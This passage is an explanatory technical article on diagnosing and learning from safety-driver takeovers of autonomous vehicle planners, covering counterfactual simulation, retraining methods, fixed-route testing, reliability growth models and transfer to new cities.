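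Engineers check the forecast separately, because the software may have detected the van correctly but wrongly predicted that it would turn off the road. Finally, they compare the plan with the path the car took. If the two differ, the fault may lie in the steering and brake control, or in a safety layer that changed the plan.

### Replaying the planner

Suppose perception estimated the van's speed at 35 km/h when it was actually 50. Engineers correct only that number and rerun the same version of the planner. If the car now waits, the wrong speed caused the turn. If it still turns, the fault is in the planner.

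Replaying a decision with corrected inputs does not always isolate the cause. A planner that uses past images may behave differently if the replay omits the seconds before the decision. Corrected inputs are also more accurate than anything the planner receives on the road. A planner that drives well only when every speed is exact is fragile, and attributing the error to perception alone would leave that weakness in place. Engineers can vary the van's speed in the replay by a few per cent and check whether the decision changes. If it does, perception and the planner probably both contributed to the error.

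*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes the opposite experiment, which keeps the scene and changes the planner. It restarts the simulation one reaction time before the failure, which is ten steps back if the reaction time is one second and the simulation runs at ten steps a second. If a modified planner avoids the failure from there, the failure was avoidable. Restarting much earlier could change the drive so much that the original situation never came up. However, a car that entered the junction too fast may be unable to avoid a failure in the last second, so the failure looks unavoidable even though the planner caused it.

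### Simulating what would have happened next

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* explains Waymo's counterfactual simulation method. Waymo gives its driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulates the next few seconds. It then checks whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user. For the published results, Waymo used the software version that was on the car at the time.

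An overlap between the simulated car and a recorded vehicle doesn't prove there would have been a collision. In Waymo's example, the self-driving car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to slow down. If the simulated car slows down instead, the recorded vehicle behind drives into the back of it. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve after a certain response time, calibrated on recorded human collisions and near-collisions.

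The choice of model can decide the verdict. In the left-turn example, a van that kept its speed would be 14.4 metres past the meeting point by the end of the five-second turn, so braking has to take off at least that distance. If its driver reacts after $\tau$ seconds and then brakes at $a$ metres per second squared, there is no contact when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a(5-\tau)^2 \ge 14.4$$

With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, the driver has about 2.8 seconds to react.

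| How the simulated van behaves | Result |
|---|---|
| It repeats its recorded movement, made while the test car was stopping | Collision |
| Its driver brakes firmly after 1.5 seconds | No contact |
| Its driver brakes firmly after 3 seconds | Collision |
| Reaction times vary, and 5% of drivers take longer than 2.8 seconds | 5% chance of a collision |

Only the last row describes the turn as a risk the planner took, rather than as simply safe or unsafe. Waymo's published results came from models that give a single response to each situation. The company said that using probabilities could be an improvement but would be more complex.

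### Waymo's 47 contacts

Waymo applied the method to 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, and added 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. It counted every contact, however light, and found 47, of which 18 were real and 29 simulated. In two of the 29, the car had a real contact after the driver took over, but the simulation without the takeover produced a worse one, so Waymo counted the simulated contact instead.

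The other 27 were contacts that, according to simulation, the takeovers prevented. Waymo says more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, which implies more than 27,000 disengagements, or more than one every 226 miles. Most of these disengagements were unrelated to safety.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
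| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stopped car | 1 | 2 |

The two columns differ sharply. Safety drivers could do little about being hit from behind, which accounts for most of the real contacts, but they seem to have prevented nearly all the conflicts at junctions and between lanes. The five simulated contacts serious enough to set off an airbag all involved an oncoming, crossing or turning vehicle. Looking only at the real crashes would make tailgating by other drivers seem like the software's main problem.

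Waymo stresses that nearly all 47 events involved a mistake by another road user, but the planner may also have contributed to some of them. In four simulated contacts, the car was signalling and slowing for a right turn when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The other driver was reckless, but a planner that allowed for that might have waited. Waymo also concedes that in the three contacts with a pedestrian or cyclist, its car had stopped in a way the other person may not have expected.

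Some results depend heavily on how the other driver is assumed to react. In the head-on case, the simulated car stopped in its lane and a driver coming the wrong way hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that this driver was drunk, exhausted or similarly impaired and wouldn't have reacted. That is plausible for someone driving on the wrong side late at night, but an alert driver might have avoided the collision. Conversely, a distracted driver might have hit the car in a case that Waymo counted as safe. The response models are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the cases with different assumptions.

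Some later studies use simpler traffic than Waymo did. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) applies counterfactual simulation to scenarios taken from crashes, but the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the test car does. The 2026 simulations by Ren and colleagues have far more realistic sensor data, but the surrounding traffic still repeats its recorded movements, so a van won't brake in response to the test car.

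### Deciding what caused the takeover

If the planner chooses well once its inputs are corrected, and still does when engineers vary those inputs slightly, the cause is in perception, prediction or the map. If it still chooses a path that leads to contact under a reasonable range of reactions by other road users, the planner is the cause. If the car would have kept its normal distance from all of them, the driver probably took over out of caution.

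A simulation without a collision isn't enough to blame the driver, though, because a car can run a red light without hitting anyone. A takeover can also have several causes. Here, the estimate of the van's speed was slightly wrong, the planner left no margin for such errors, and the driver was new to the route. Recording only one of these causes would lose information engineers could use.

### Automating the search for a cause

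Going through these steps by hand is slow when a fleet produces thousands of takeovers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, tried to automate part of the work. They analysed 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and divided the critical ones into four classes:

- a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road;
- a vehicle overtakes and suddenly cuts in;
- the driver takes over casually, with nothing wrong;
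- the driver takes over for a reason unrelated to the planner, such as debris that perception missed.

The method assumes that a learned planner fails when a road user moves in a way that was rare in its training data. A second model learns from the planner's past data how road users usually move. For each road user in the recording, the software samples 1,000 possible positions one second ahead, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates the probability of the road user's actual position. A movement counts as out-of-distribution if this probability, $e_i(t)$ for road user $i$ at time $t$, is below 0.01%.

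The software searches backwards from the takeover to the start of the recording and takes the earliest such movement as the start of the cause:

$$b_i = \min\{\,t : e_i(t) < 0.0001\,\}$$

In one case, the model predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up. The software marked that moment as the start of the takeover's cause. If it finds no out-of-distribution movement by anyone, it classifies the takeover as casual and excludes it from training.

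This rule is the weakest part of the method. In the left-turn example, the van drives straight on at a steady speed. If the planner turns in front of it, the software detects nothing unusual and classes a dangerous planning error as a casual takeover. It would make the same mistake with a car that stays stopped on a clear road. The method can find failures triggered by another road user's odd behaviour, but not bad decisions in familiar scenes.

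The published accuracy figures also don't measure how well the software finds failures of the first kind. Zhou and colleagues took 2,400 frames of normal driving, treated each as a casual takeover, and found that the software correctly reported no cause in 2,221 of them (92.5%). When they counted only road users within 20 metres, the figure rose to 99.7%. In a simulation with debris on the road, the software correctly found no planner-related cause in 568 of 600 frames (94.7%). All these figures measure false alarms, so a program that never found a cause would score 100% on each. Zhou and colleagues give examples of successful detections but no detection rate for real planner failures.

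Using frames of normal driving in place of casual takeovers also makes the test easier for the software. A nervous driver is more likely to take over when someone nearby moves oddly, which is also when the software is most likely to raise a false alarm.

### Retraining on the cause

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether knowing when the cause began helps to improve a planner. They rebuilt 100 cases from each of the first two classes in the CARLA simulator. Training switches at random between having the simulated road user repeat the recorded behaviour that led to the takeover and having it react to the car from the moment the cause began. The planner therefore encounters the dangerous movement but can't memorise one recording.

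The *DRARL* planner was trained by reinforcement learning on less than 5% of the cases in each class. The comparison planners were trained either on a plain replay of the recordings or on the same mixture with a randomly chosen starting moment. The tests included harmless variants, such as a pedestrian who speeds up only slightly, to reveal excessive caution. The shares of cases in which the *DRARL* planner got stuck can be calculated from its other results.

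| Training | Crossing: collided | Crossing: stuck | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: stuck | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 45% | 0% | 55% | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Random starting moment | 12% | 39% | 49% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| *DRARL* | 0% | 18% | 82% | 6% | 13% | 81% |

The gain over plain replay is large. The planner hardly improved when the researchers used the moment of the takeover as the starting moment, but starting as early as possible wasn't best either. The planner trained with this method got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases, while the one trained on plain replays never did, so Zhou and colleagues are too generous when they say that the method keeps the planner from becoming overly conservative.

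The real takeovers came from robotaxis, but the researchers tested a different planner, which they had trained in CARLA on the same map as the test cases. The experiment therefore shows that the method can improve a planner in simulation on rebuilt cases, but not why the robotaxis' own planner failed or that retraining would have fixed it.

### Learning to avoid disengagements

A simpler idea is to skip the diagnosis and train directly on the takeovers. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, did this with a small wheeled robot on pavements. A person followed it with a remote control and disengaged it whenever it hit something, strayed into the street or a driveway, or was about to do either. The robot covered 17.4 km in six hours, with 1,926 disengagements, or one every nine metres.

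A neural network learned to predict, from the camera image and a series of planned steering actions, how likely a disengagement was at each step. The robot then chose the actions that minimise

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\Big(\hat d_{t+h} + \alpha\,\lVert a_{t+h}-g\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $\hat d$ is the predicted probability of a disengagement, $a$ the steering action and $g$ the direction the robot is supposed to go. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the direction matters. It was zero in the experiments, because the routes had no junctions.

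On 2.3 km of new pavement, *LaND* averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for a robot trained by imitation on the same data. After more training on data from another 1.3 km stretch, *LaND*'s average there rose from 101 to 218 metres. This shows that it learned that stretch, but not that it would improve elsewhere.

The robot could steer but had no separate action for stopping. A car can stop, so a planner that learns only to avoid takeovers can do so by keeping the car still at the kerb. The network also learns the habits of whoever holds the remote control. This does little harm on a pavement, since most people agree about what counts as driving into the street, but they agree much less about how close a car may come to a cyclist.

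### Corrected actions and preferences

More recent work uses what the driver did after taking over. The most direct approach is to add the driver's actions to the training data and have the planner imitate them. This shows the planner how to get out of trouble, but it doesn't specifically tell it to stop doing what got it there. Preference training adds that part. If $y_w$ is the expert's action in situation $x$ and $y_l$ is the planner's, training reduces

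$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the planner gives an action, $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly training separates the two actions. The loss falls as the expert's action becomes more probable relative to the planner's.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, combined the two approaches on Bench2Drive. Their planner completed 25.4% of the 220 routes before the extra training. One round of imitation raised this to 29.8%, and imitation followed by preference training raised it to 34.9%. With 220 routes, the five-point difference between the two could be due to chance. After four rounds with fresh takeovers each time, the planner reached 40.8%, a gain too large to dismiss as chance. A fifth round brought no further improvement.

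The "expert" was a program in the simulator that took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed too much from the planner's. Unlike a human driver, it never gets bored, nervous or distracted, so these results don't show how well the method handles human takeovers. *CoReVLA* (2025) comes closer by having people take over in an immersive driving simulator.

Even after takeover training, the *TakeAD* planner still tended to stay stopped, so Liu and colleagues added a rule that applies the throttle for a second when the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. On the planner without takeover training, this rule cut the share of routes that ran out of time from 28.8% to 14.3%. The share of successful routes barely changed, because the car committed more infractions once it was moving.

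### Learning from the seconds before a takeover

Drivers often correct a planner late, and a planner that copies their corrections will learn to react late too. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by also training on the second before each takeover. They had no demonstration of the right action at that point, so they used language to train the planner. It generates a short sentence about what it is doing before it plans a path, and they trained it to generate one like "stop now to avoid a collision" a second before the takeover.

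The planner was then trained in two-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes, with penalties for straying from the expert's path and for hitting other road users. Its driving score on Bench2Drive was 4.9 points higher than that of SimLingo, the model it started from, and its average time to collision was 11.8% longer. The expert was again a program, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

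Ren and colleagues used 11,162 takeovers by real people. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. The researchers shifted each human correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier, then added variations of the paths the planner had proposed. A second network learned to score all these candidate paths.

If a takeover followed within six seconds, training lowered the score of the path the car had taken, compared with the alternatives. Ren and colleagues didn't rank that path against the planner's own plan, because the car makes a new plan ten times a second and nobody knows how the old one would have ended. A candidate replaced the recorded path as the training target only if it scored clearly higher, which happened in about a third of the moments before takeovers. Replacing the target more freely gave a slightly worse planner.

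They tested the results in simulated scenes from other takeovers. The numbers of cases follow from the published percentages.

| Situation | Cases | Deployed planner | After copying the recorded drives | After Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Junction | 189 | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 61% | 79% | 82% |
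| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 41% | 39% | 51% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 43% | 64% | 72% |
| All | 587 | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Copying the human drives helped overall but made the planner slightly worse at cut-ins, as one might expect if some of those corrections came too late or weren't needed. The full method did best overall, and its 37 extra successes over plain copying are probably not due to chance. Its lead in left turns was only four cases. The surrounding traffic doesn't react, so the test can't show whether the planner learned to negotiate with an oncoming driver or only to avoid a recorded car.

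Another way to learn more from each takeover is to create variations of it. *DTCCL* (2025) does this for an autonomous bus by changing how the surrounding road users move while keeping the route the same. It reports planning performance 48.6% better than with direct retraining on urban bus routes.

### The errors nobody noticed

Takeover data contain only the errors that a driver noticed. A sudden swerve gets a label nearly every time, but passing cyclists 20 centimetres too close may never get one. If a planner makes 100 errors of each kind, and drivers react to 90 of the swerves but only 10 of the close passes, swerves will appear nine times as often as close passes in the training data.

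Many methods treat driving without a takeover as good driving. *LaND* counts a stretch without a disengagement as a success, and Ren and colleagues use normal self-driving as an example to follow. If the car passes a cyclist too closely and nobody notices, the planner then learns from that pass as an example of good driving.

Reviewers can find planner errors that didn't lead to a takeover by checking a random sample of uneventful drives. Suppose they check 300 of 10,000 uneventful passes through a junction and find six planner errors. That would suggest about 200 unnoticed errors across all 10,000 passes, which may well be more than the number of takeovers at that junction. Reviewers miss errors too, but unlike the driver, they can watch a scene twice and measure the gap to a cyclist.

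### The risk of an overcautious planner

The opposite problem is unnecessary takeovers. If training treats each one as an error, the planner learns to avoid manoeuvres that were fine. It then hesitates more, and drivers take over because it is holding up traffic, which adds more takeovers to the next round of training.

Unneeded takeovers may be common. The deployed planner in Ren and colleagues' tests got through 71% of the takeover scenes without failing. Some of those takeovers may still have been needed, because the published criteria mainly cover collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, so a car that missed its turning could pass. The result still suggests that engineers should simulate a takeover before they train on it.

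The same criteria make overcaution hard to detect because they don't include progress. A planner could raise its success rate partly by waiting more. Ren and colleagues show the retrained car stopping for a pedestrian and then driving on normally, which is encouraging but only one example. A better test set would pair each dangerous scene with a harmless version, as Zhou and colleagues did, and count getting stuck as a failure. Training can also help reduce overcaution. Gao and colleagues' simulated expert also takes over when the car is stuck in dense traffic after missing chances to change lanes, so hesitation counts as a mistake during training.

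### What each error looks like in a log

Most planner errors leave a recognisable trace, but other faults can leave a similar one. Most of the tests in the table change one thing and rerun the planner.

| Planner error | Trace in the log | What can mimic it | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors build up into drift | The car moves steadily further from its lane centre | A wrong position estimate, or weak steering control | Start the planner from the drifted position with the correct location and see whether it returns |
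| It copies its last action | The plan stays the same after the scene changes | Late detection | Replace the past images with copies of the current one |
| It stays stopped | No throttle on a clear road | A false object, or a misread traffic light | Keep the scene but raise the speed input to walking pace |
| It cuts a corner towards a route point | The path heads straight for the point | A misplaced lane on the map | Move the point along the route and see whether the path follows |
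| It averages two manoeuvres | The car creeps into the junction without going or waiting | Deliberate creeping to get a better view | Check whether its speed falls between two groups of human drivers in similar scenes |
| It accepts an unsafe gap | The turn takes longer than the gap lasts | An underestimated van speed | Correct the speed, then vary how quickly the van's driver reacts |
| It freezes | The planner rejects every path, cycle after cycle | A road that really is blocked | Let the simulated road users react to a slow start |
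| It wavers | The plan alternates between going and waiting | Detections that flicker | Hold the detections and forecasts steady |
| It brakes late | The object list shows the danger well before the plan changes | Slow brakes, or a speed estimate that lags | Correct the speeds and time the gap between the danger and the new plan |
| It ignores an unusual vehicle | The vehicle is on the list, but the plan doesn't respond | A wrong position or size | Swap in a common vehicle with the same size and movement |
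| It brakes harder than necessary | Strong braking with plenty of room | A false object, or a safety layer that overrode the plan | Remove the object, and compare the planner's original path with the final one |

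## What a fixed route reveals and what it hides

Engineers can trace a fault more easily when they see the same situation many times, as they can when a vehicle drives the same roads every day. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, has a "hub-to-hub" category for vehicles that carry passengers or goods on "a predefined route with fixed start and end points". A separate category covers vehicles operating within a predefined area, as robotaxis typically do. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) rewrote the category for automated parking but left these two unchanged.

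A robotaxi chooses its route between addresses, so its planner must handle every permitted turn in the area. On a fixed route, engineers know every junction and stop in advance. The operational design domain is geographically narrow, but the traffic can be as difficult as anywhere else in the city.

### Many passes through one junction

On the invented 12 km loop, safety drivers took over 30 times in 500 laps, including 18 times at the unprotected left turn. A robotaxi driving the same 6,000 km in an area with 600 km of streets would pass each stretch about ten times and make that left turn on only some of those passes. Even if it made the turn ten times, at the same 3.6% takeover rate, there is a 69% chance that nobody would take over. After 500 laps, the loop's engineers can compare 18 takeovers at the turn with 482 successful turns.

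Driving the same route repeatedly also helps engineers distinguish a persistent fault, which usually causes takeovers on many different days, from a one-off event. If a driver takes over at a junction once in 500 passes because a crane is blocking the exit, the junction itself probably isn't the problem. A single takeover can still come from a persistent fault with a rare trigger, such as low winter sun, so engineers should replay it before dismissing it.

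A fixed route also lets a team compare software versions at the same place. If the takeover rate at the turn were still 3.6%, a new version would have only a 5% chance of getting through 82 attempts without a takeover. So 82 laps without a takeover there, or about 980 km, are good evidence of improvement. Smaller gains take much more driving to confirm. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3.6% to 1.8%, the team would need about 1,270 attempts with each version, or some 15,000 km each. It should alternate the versions from day to day so that seasonal differences, such as darker evenings in November than in June, don't skew the comparison.

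The comparison should include places where the old version had no trouble. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) retrained two learned planners on seven groups of scenes, one group after another, and ran the old and new versions on the same 56 simulated scenarios. To pass, a planner had to avoid collisions that were its fault, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make some progress.

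| Planner and type of retraining | Passed before | Newly failed | Newly passed | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all parameters | 32 | 19 | 4 | 17 |
| Diffusion Planner, small added modules only | 48 | 28 | 2 | 22 |
| Diffusion Planner, the same, with some old examples mixed in | 48 | 1 | 2 | 49 |

No type of retraining in the main experiments measurably improved on the original planner in closed loop. Training on one group at a time is a severe test, and training on all the groups together recovered much of the lost performance. The results still show why engineers should count newly failed cases as well as the total. On a fixed route, they would find many of these failures within a few laps because the vehicle keeps returning to places it used to handle well.

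### Measuring improvement

Suppose 20 of the 30 takeovers on the loop happened in the first 3,000 km and 10 in the next 3,000. Reliability engineers often describe a system that improves during testing with the growth model

$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta}$$

where $N(t)$ is the expected number of takeovers in the first $t$ kilometres and $\lambda$ sets the scale. If $\beta$ is 1, the rate is constant, and if it is below 1, the rate is falling. Doubling the distance raised the total from 20 to 30, so $2^\beta = 1.5$ and

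$$\beta = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 2} \approx 0.585$$

The current rate is the slope of the curve at 6,000 km:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{\beta N}{t} = \frac{0.585 \times 30}{6{,}000}$$

This is about one takeover per 342 km, compared with an average of one per 200 km over the whole test and one per 300 km over the second half. The model's figure is better than either average because the model assumes the rate was still falling during the second half. The model predicts eight takeovers in the next 3,000 km, which the team can check. It also suggests that further progress will be slow, since reaching one takeover per 1,000 km would require about 80,000 km of testing in total.

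The model assumes that takeovers are independent, that their rate falls smoothly, and that the route, traffic and drivers' habits stay the same. Thirty takeovers are also too few to estimate $\beta$ well. A split of 20 to 10 gives a 95% interval for $\beta$ of about 0.27 to 1.08, which just includes 1, the value that means no improvement.

A sudden change in the takeover rate can look like steady improvement. In the earlier example of a faulty release, 12 takeovers at the left turn happened within 50 laps. If those laps were all in the first half, and the other eight takeovers in that half happened during its remaining 200 laps, the rate outside the faulty release was one per 300 km, the same as in the second half. Withdrawing the faulty release would then explain the entire improvement, and the model's forecast of further progress would have no basis.

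### Estimating how many causes remain unseen

Engineers also want to know whether the next takeover will have a cause they haven't seen before. The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of causes that have appeared exactly once, $n_1$, and the total number of takeovers, $n$:

$$P(\text{new cause}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

If 5 of the 30 recorded takeovers have causes seen only once, the chance that the next takeover will have a new cause is 5/30, or about 17%. This estimate comes from treating each recorded takeover in turn as if it had come last. The rest of the log would already contain the cause for 25 of them, but not for the other five.

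The estimate assumes that the mix of causes stays the same, but the mix should change if the planner is improving. If engineers have fixed only causes that occurred more than once, new causes should still appear at about the old rate of five per 6,000 km, or one per 1,200 km. If takeovers now happen once per 342 km, about 28% of them will have new causes. A rising share of unfamiliar causes can therefore be a sign that repairs are working.

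The 17% applies only to this loop. On another street, the chance of a new cause could be much higher.

### What repetition hides

A team that spends months on the same 12 km loop will tune its planner to that loop. Engineers can do this by hand, for example by adjusting a weight until the car passes one awkward loading bay smoothly. A learned planner retrained on takeovers from the loop may pick up shortcuts, such as using a particular building as the cue to turn. Its takeover rate will fall on the loop, but it may not turn any better elsewhere.

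Safety drivers learn the route too. After a few weeks, a driver knows where the planner tends to pull out in front of vans and may take over there before it starts to do so. The same driver may also have learned that the car always hesitates at one roundabout and then continues, and so not take over there. Takeovers could fall from 20 to 10 this way without any change to the software, and the growth model would give the same $\beta$ as if the software had improved.

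Roadworks can make months of tuning on a fixed route ineffective in a morning. Moving a bus stop 30 metres can do the same if buses then have to pull out into the queue for a traffic light. The record of earlier laps is little help in predicting these failures, because none of those laps included the new layout.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, measured the effect of such changes in the CARLA simulator. They built 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but the second differed in one respect, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, a parked car at an unusual angle or a completely blocked road. The table shows the share of routes that the four best learned models and a rule-based program completed successfully.

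| Model | What it receives | Familiar version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Rule-based program | True information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Across the seven learned models in the study, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. PlanT 2.0, the most informative case for planning, had the largest drop. It was given the location of every object, so poor perception can't explain its losses. TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive into it at full speed.

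The rule-based program is a less useful comparison, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its score shows that nearly all the changed routes were drivable, but not that hand-written planners cope better with surprises nobody has written rules for.

### Testing on a held-out route

To find out how much of an improvement is specific to one route, a team can keep a second route out of training and tuning. The manoeuvres on the two routes should be as similar as possible, for example left turns with similar oncoming traffic, speed limits and visibility. The team should then compare takeovers per manoeuvre rather than per kilometre, since one route may have more left turns than the other.

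Matching is never perfect, so the team should also run the old software on both routes. Suppose each version makes 200 left turns on each route, with these invented results:

| Software | Takeovers on the tuned route | Takeovers on the held-out route |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 14 | 16 |
| After tuning | 4 | 14 |

The old version did about equally well on the familiar and held-out routes, which suggests that their turns are comparable. Tuning cut takeovers from 14 to 4 on the familiar route but made little difference on the held-out one. After tuning, the takeover rate on the held-out route was 3.5 times the rate on the familiar route, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 10. The size of the gap is uncertain, but most of the improvement doesn't seem to have carried over.

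Safety drivers can also distort this test, because someone who knows the first route by heart may be nervous on the second. The test works best with drivers who are new to both routes and with simulations of what would have happened without each takeover. Once engineers start fixing faults they found on the held-out route, they need a different route for the next test.

### Evidence from buses, shuttles and a test van

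*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent trial on a fixed route. Over four days in September 2025, the team drove a research van, a converted Volkswagen Multivan, on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km with city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway. The van covered 236 km in 26 rides and had 30 disengagements, or one every 7.9 km (Poisson interval about 5.5 to 11.7 km). The count leaves out two rides on which the team knew that lidar-based object detection wasn't working.

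| Cause | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Perception lost an object it had been tracking | 8 |
| Perception misread a traffic light | 4 |
| The planner got stuck behind vehicles standing in the lane | 6 |
| The planner didn't allow for traffic hidden from view | 2 |
| The safety driver was overcautious | 6 |
| The link between the software and the vehicle failed | 3 |
| The position estimate drifted | 1 |

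The van ran Autoware, which divides planning among separate modules. Seegert and colleagues trained the object detector and the traffic-light classifier but do not describe the planner as learned. The results therefore do not directly measure how often a learned planner would fail on this route. They show in which situations a planner failed there and how useful it is to drive the same route repeatedly to find them.

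All six deadlocks happened on the final segment, where the planner couldn't distinguish a parked vehicle from one waiting in a queue. Six deadlocks in at most 26 passes point to a persistent weakness. The position error happened only once, when the estimate drifted by about two metres on the highway and ended the ride. The team couldn't establish whether the sensor or the software was at fault.

The researchers suggest that the van could have recognised a parked vehicle from its hazard lights, brake lights or signs of a delivery, but that writing rules for all of these would be complicated. They favour models that can interpret the wider scene. A learned planner might do better here if its training data included enough similar cases, but the trial didn't test one.

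Small error rates also add up on a route. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. At that rate, it would disengage at one or more of the route's 13 lights on about 15% of rides.

The Good-Turing estimate from the van's log also depends on how engineers sort the causes. Of the seven causes in the table, only the position error appears once, so the estimated chance that the next disengagement has a new cause is 1 in 30, or 3%. The published descriptions allow a finer division. One of the four traffic-light errors involved a missed green light, one of the six cautious takeovers happened at a stop line, and one of the three lost connections happened while the van was stationary. Counting these as separate causes raises the estimate to 4 in 30, or 13%.

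There is less evidence from passenger services. From July to December 2023, North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT) ran the university shuttle described earlier, a Navya vehicle that shared its 2.2-mile route and six stops with ordinary buses. The shuttle made 825 trips, or about 1,800 miles if each covered the whole route. Lost signals, technical faults and environmental conditions all caused disengagements. The shuttle ran only on weekdays between 8:30 am and 4:30 pm, with a break to charge, so its record includes no weekend or late-evening driving, and none on other routes.

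It isn't clear whether the shuttle's planner was learned, so the trial is better evidence about running a service than about learned planning. Government Technology's *Small AV Shuttles Not Yet Suitable for Transit Operations* reports that NCDOT concluded from both this pilot and another in Cary that the technology was not mature enough for a conventional transit service. The vehicles were too slow for most riders and had too many limitations in urban traffic.

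The US Department of Transportation's *Future automated shuttle deployments should incorporate route design features* (2025) draws on the pilots to recommend dedicated lanes and simpler operating environments, which would reduce disengagements. This makes sense for a bus operator, since passengers benefit whether the road or the software has improved. But anyone using the disengagement rate to judge the planner needs to know when the road changed.

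Autoware has also driven a bus on a public route in Fukaya, Japan. According to Seegert and colleagues, the study of that bus tested a tool for logging interventions and didn't analyse their causes. The retraining in the *DTCCL* bus study varied only the traffic. Retraining of this kind should discourage a planner from memorising how other vehicles move, but it doesn't test the planner on a new road layout.

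### Learned planners on unfamiliar roads

Studies of transfer between cities give some idea of how a learned planner performs on roads outside its training data. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained SparseDrive, a model that plans from sensor data, only on recordings from Boston. They then ran open-loop tests there and in three districts of Singapore, and also tried a method that adapts the model while it is in use.

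| Location | Error | Collision rate | Error after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | Not applicable |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m |

The error roughly doubled in Singapore, and adaptation recovered between 10% and 36% of the loss. Some of the added error may have come from perception, because SparseDrive also had to recognise unfamiliar streets. One-North and Queenstown had almost the same error, but the collision rate was more than four times as high in One-North. *CityGen* (2026) also splits nuScenes by location and reports significantly worse planning and perception results in unseen cities.

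*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests in which the planner received object and road data directly. A planner trained by imitation in Boston reached its goal in 42% of nine-second scenarios in Singapore. The researchers then built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and approximate traffic density. Copies of the planner trained together in it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the original's behaviour. The success rate rose to more than 90% without training on any recordings of local drivers.

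Moving from Boston to Singapore is an extreme change, because traffic keeps to the other side of the road. Moving a bus to another line in its own city should be easier. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Wayve suggesting that large models can drive in a new city without local training if the city resembles those they learned from. Wayve still needed local demonstrations where traffic patterns differed markedly.

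A small amount of local data may help a lot, but the evidence depends on how researchers measure the benefit. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a learned planner with a separate add-on module for each of four training areas. On three unfamiliar maps, choosing the best module for each scene in hindsight reduced the average sideways offset by only 0.9 metres. Retraining with 20 scenes from one of the new maps, mixed with 200 old ones, gave an average offset of 6.9 metres across the three maps, compared with 12.4 metres for the module from the nearest training area.

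The offset is a crude measure because it records how far the planned path moves sideways from the direction of the starting lane, and a correct path round a bend also moves sideways. Two other methods scored well by producing paths that barely moved or took no account of the scene. When the researchers retrained the planner on three nuPlan cities and tested it in a fourth, the offset improved but closed-loop driving got worse. They also ran tests with a real vehicle, but on a course in one of the original training areas, so those tests don't show how well the planner transfers to new areas.

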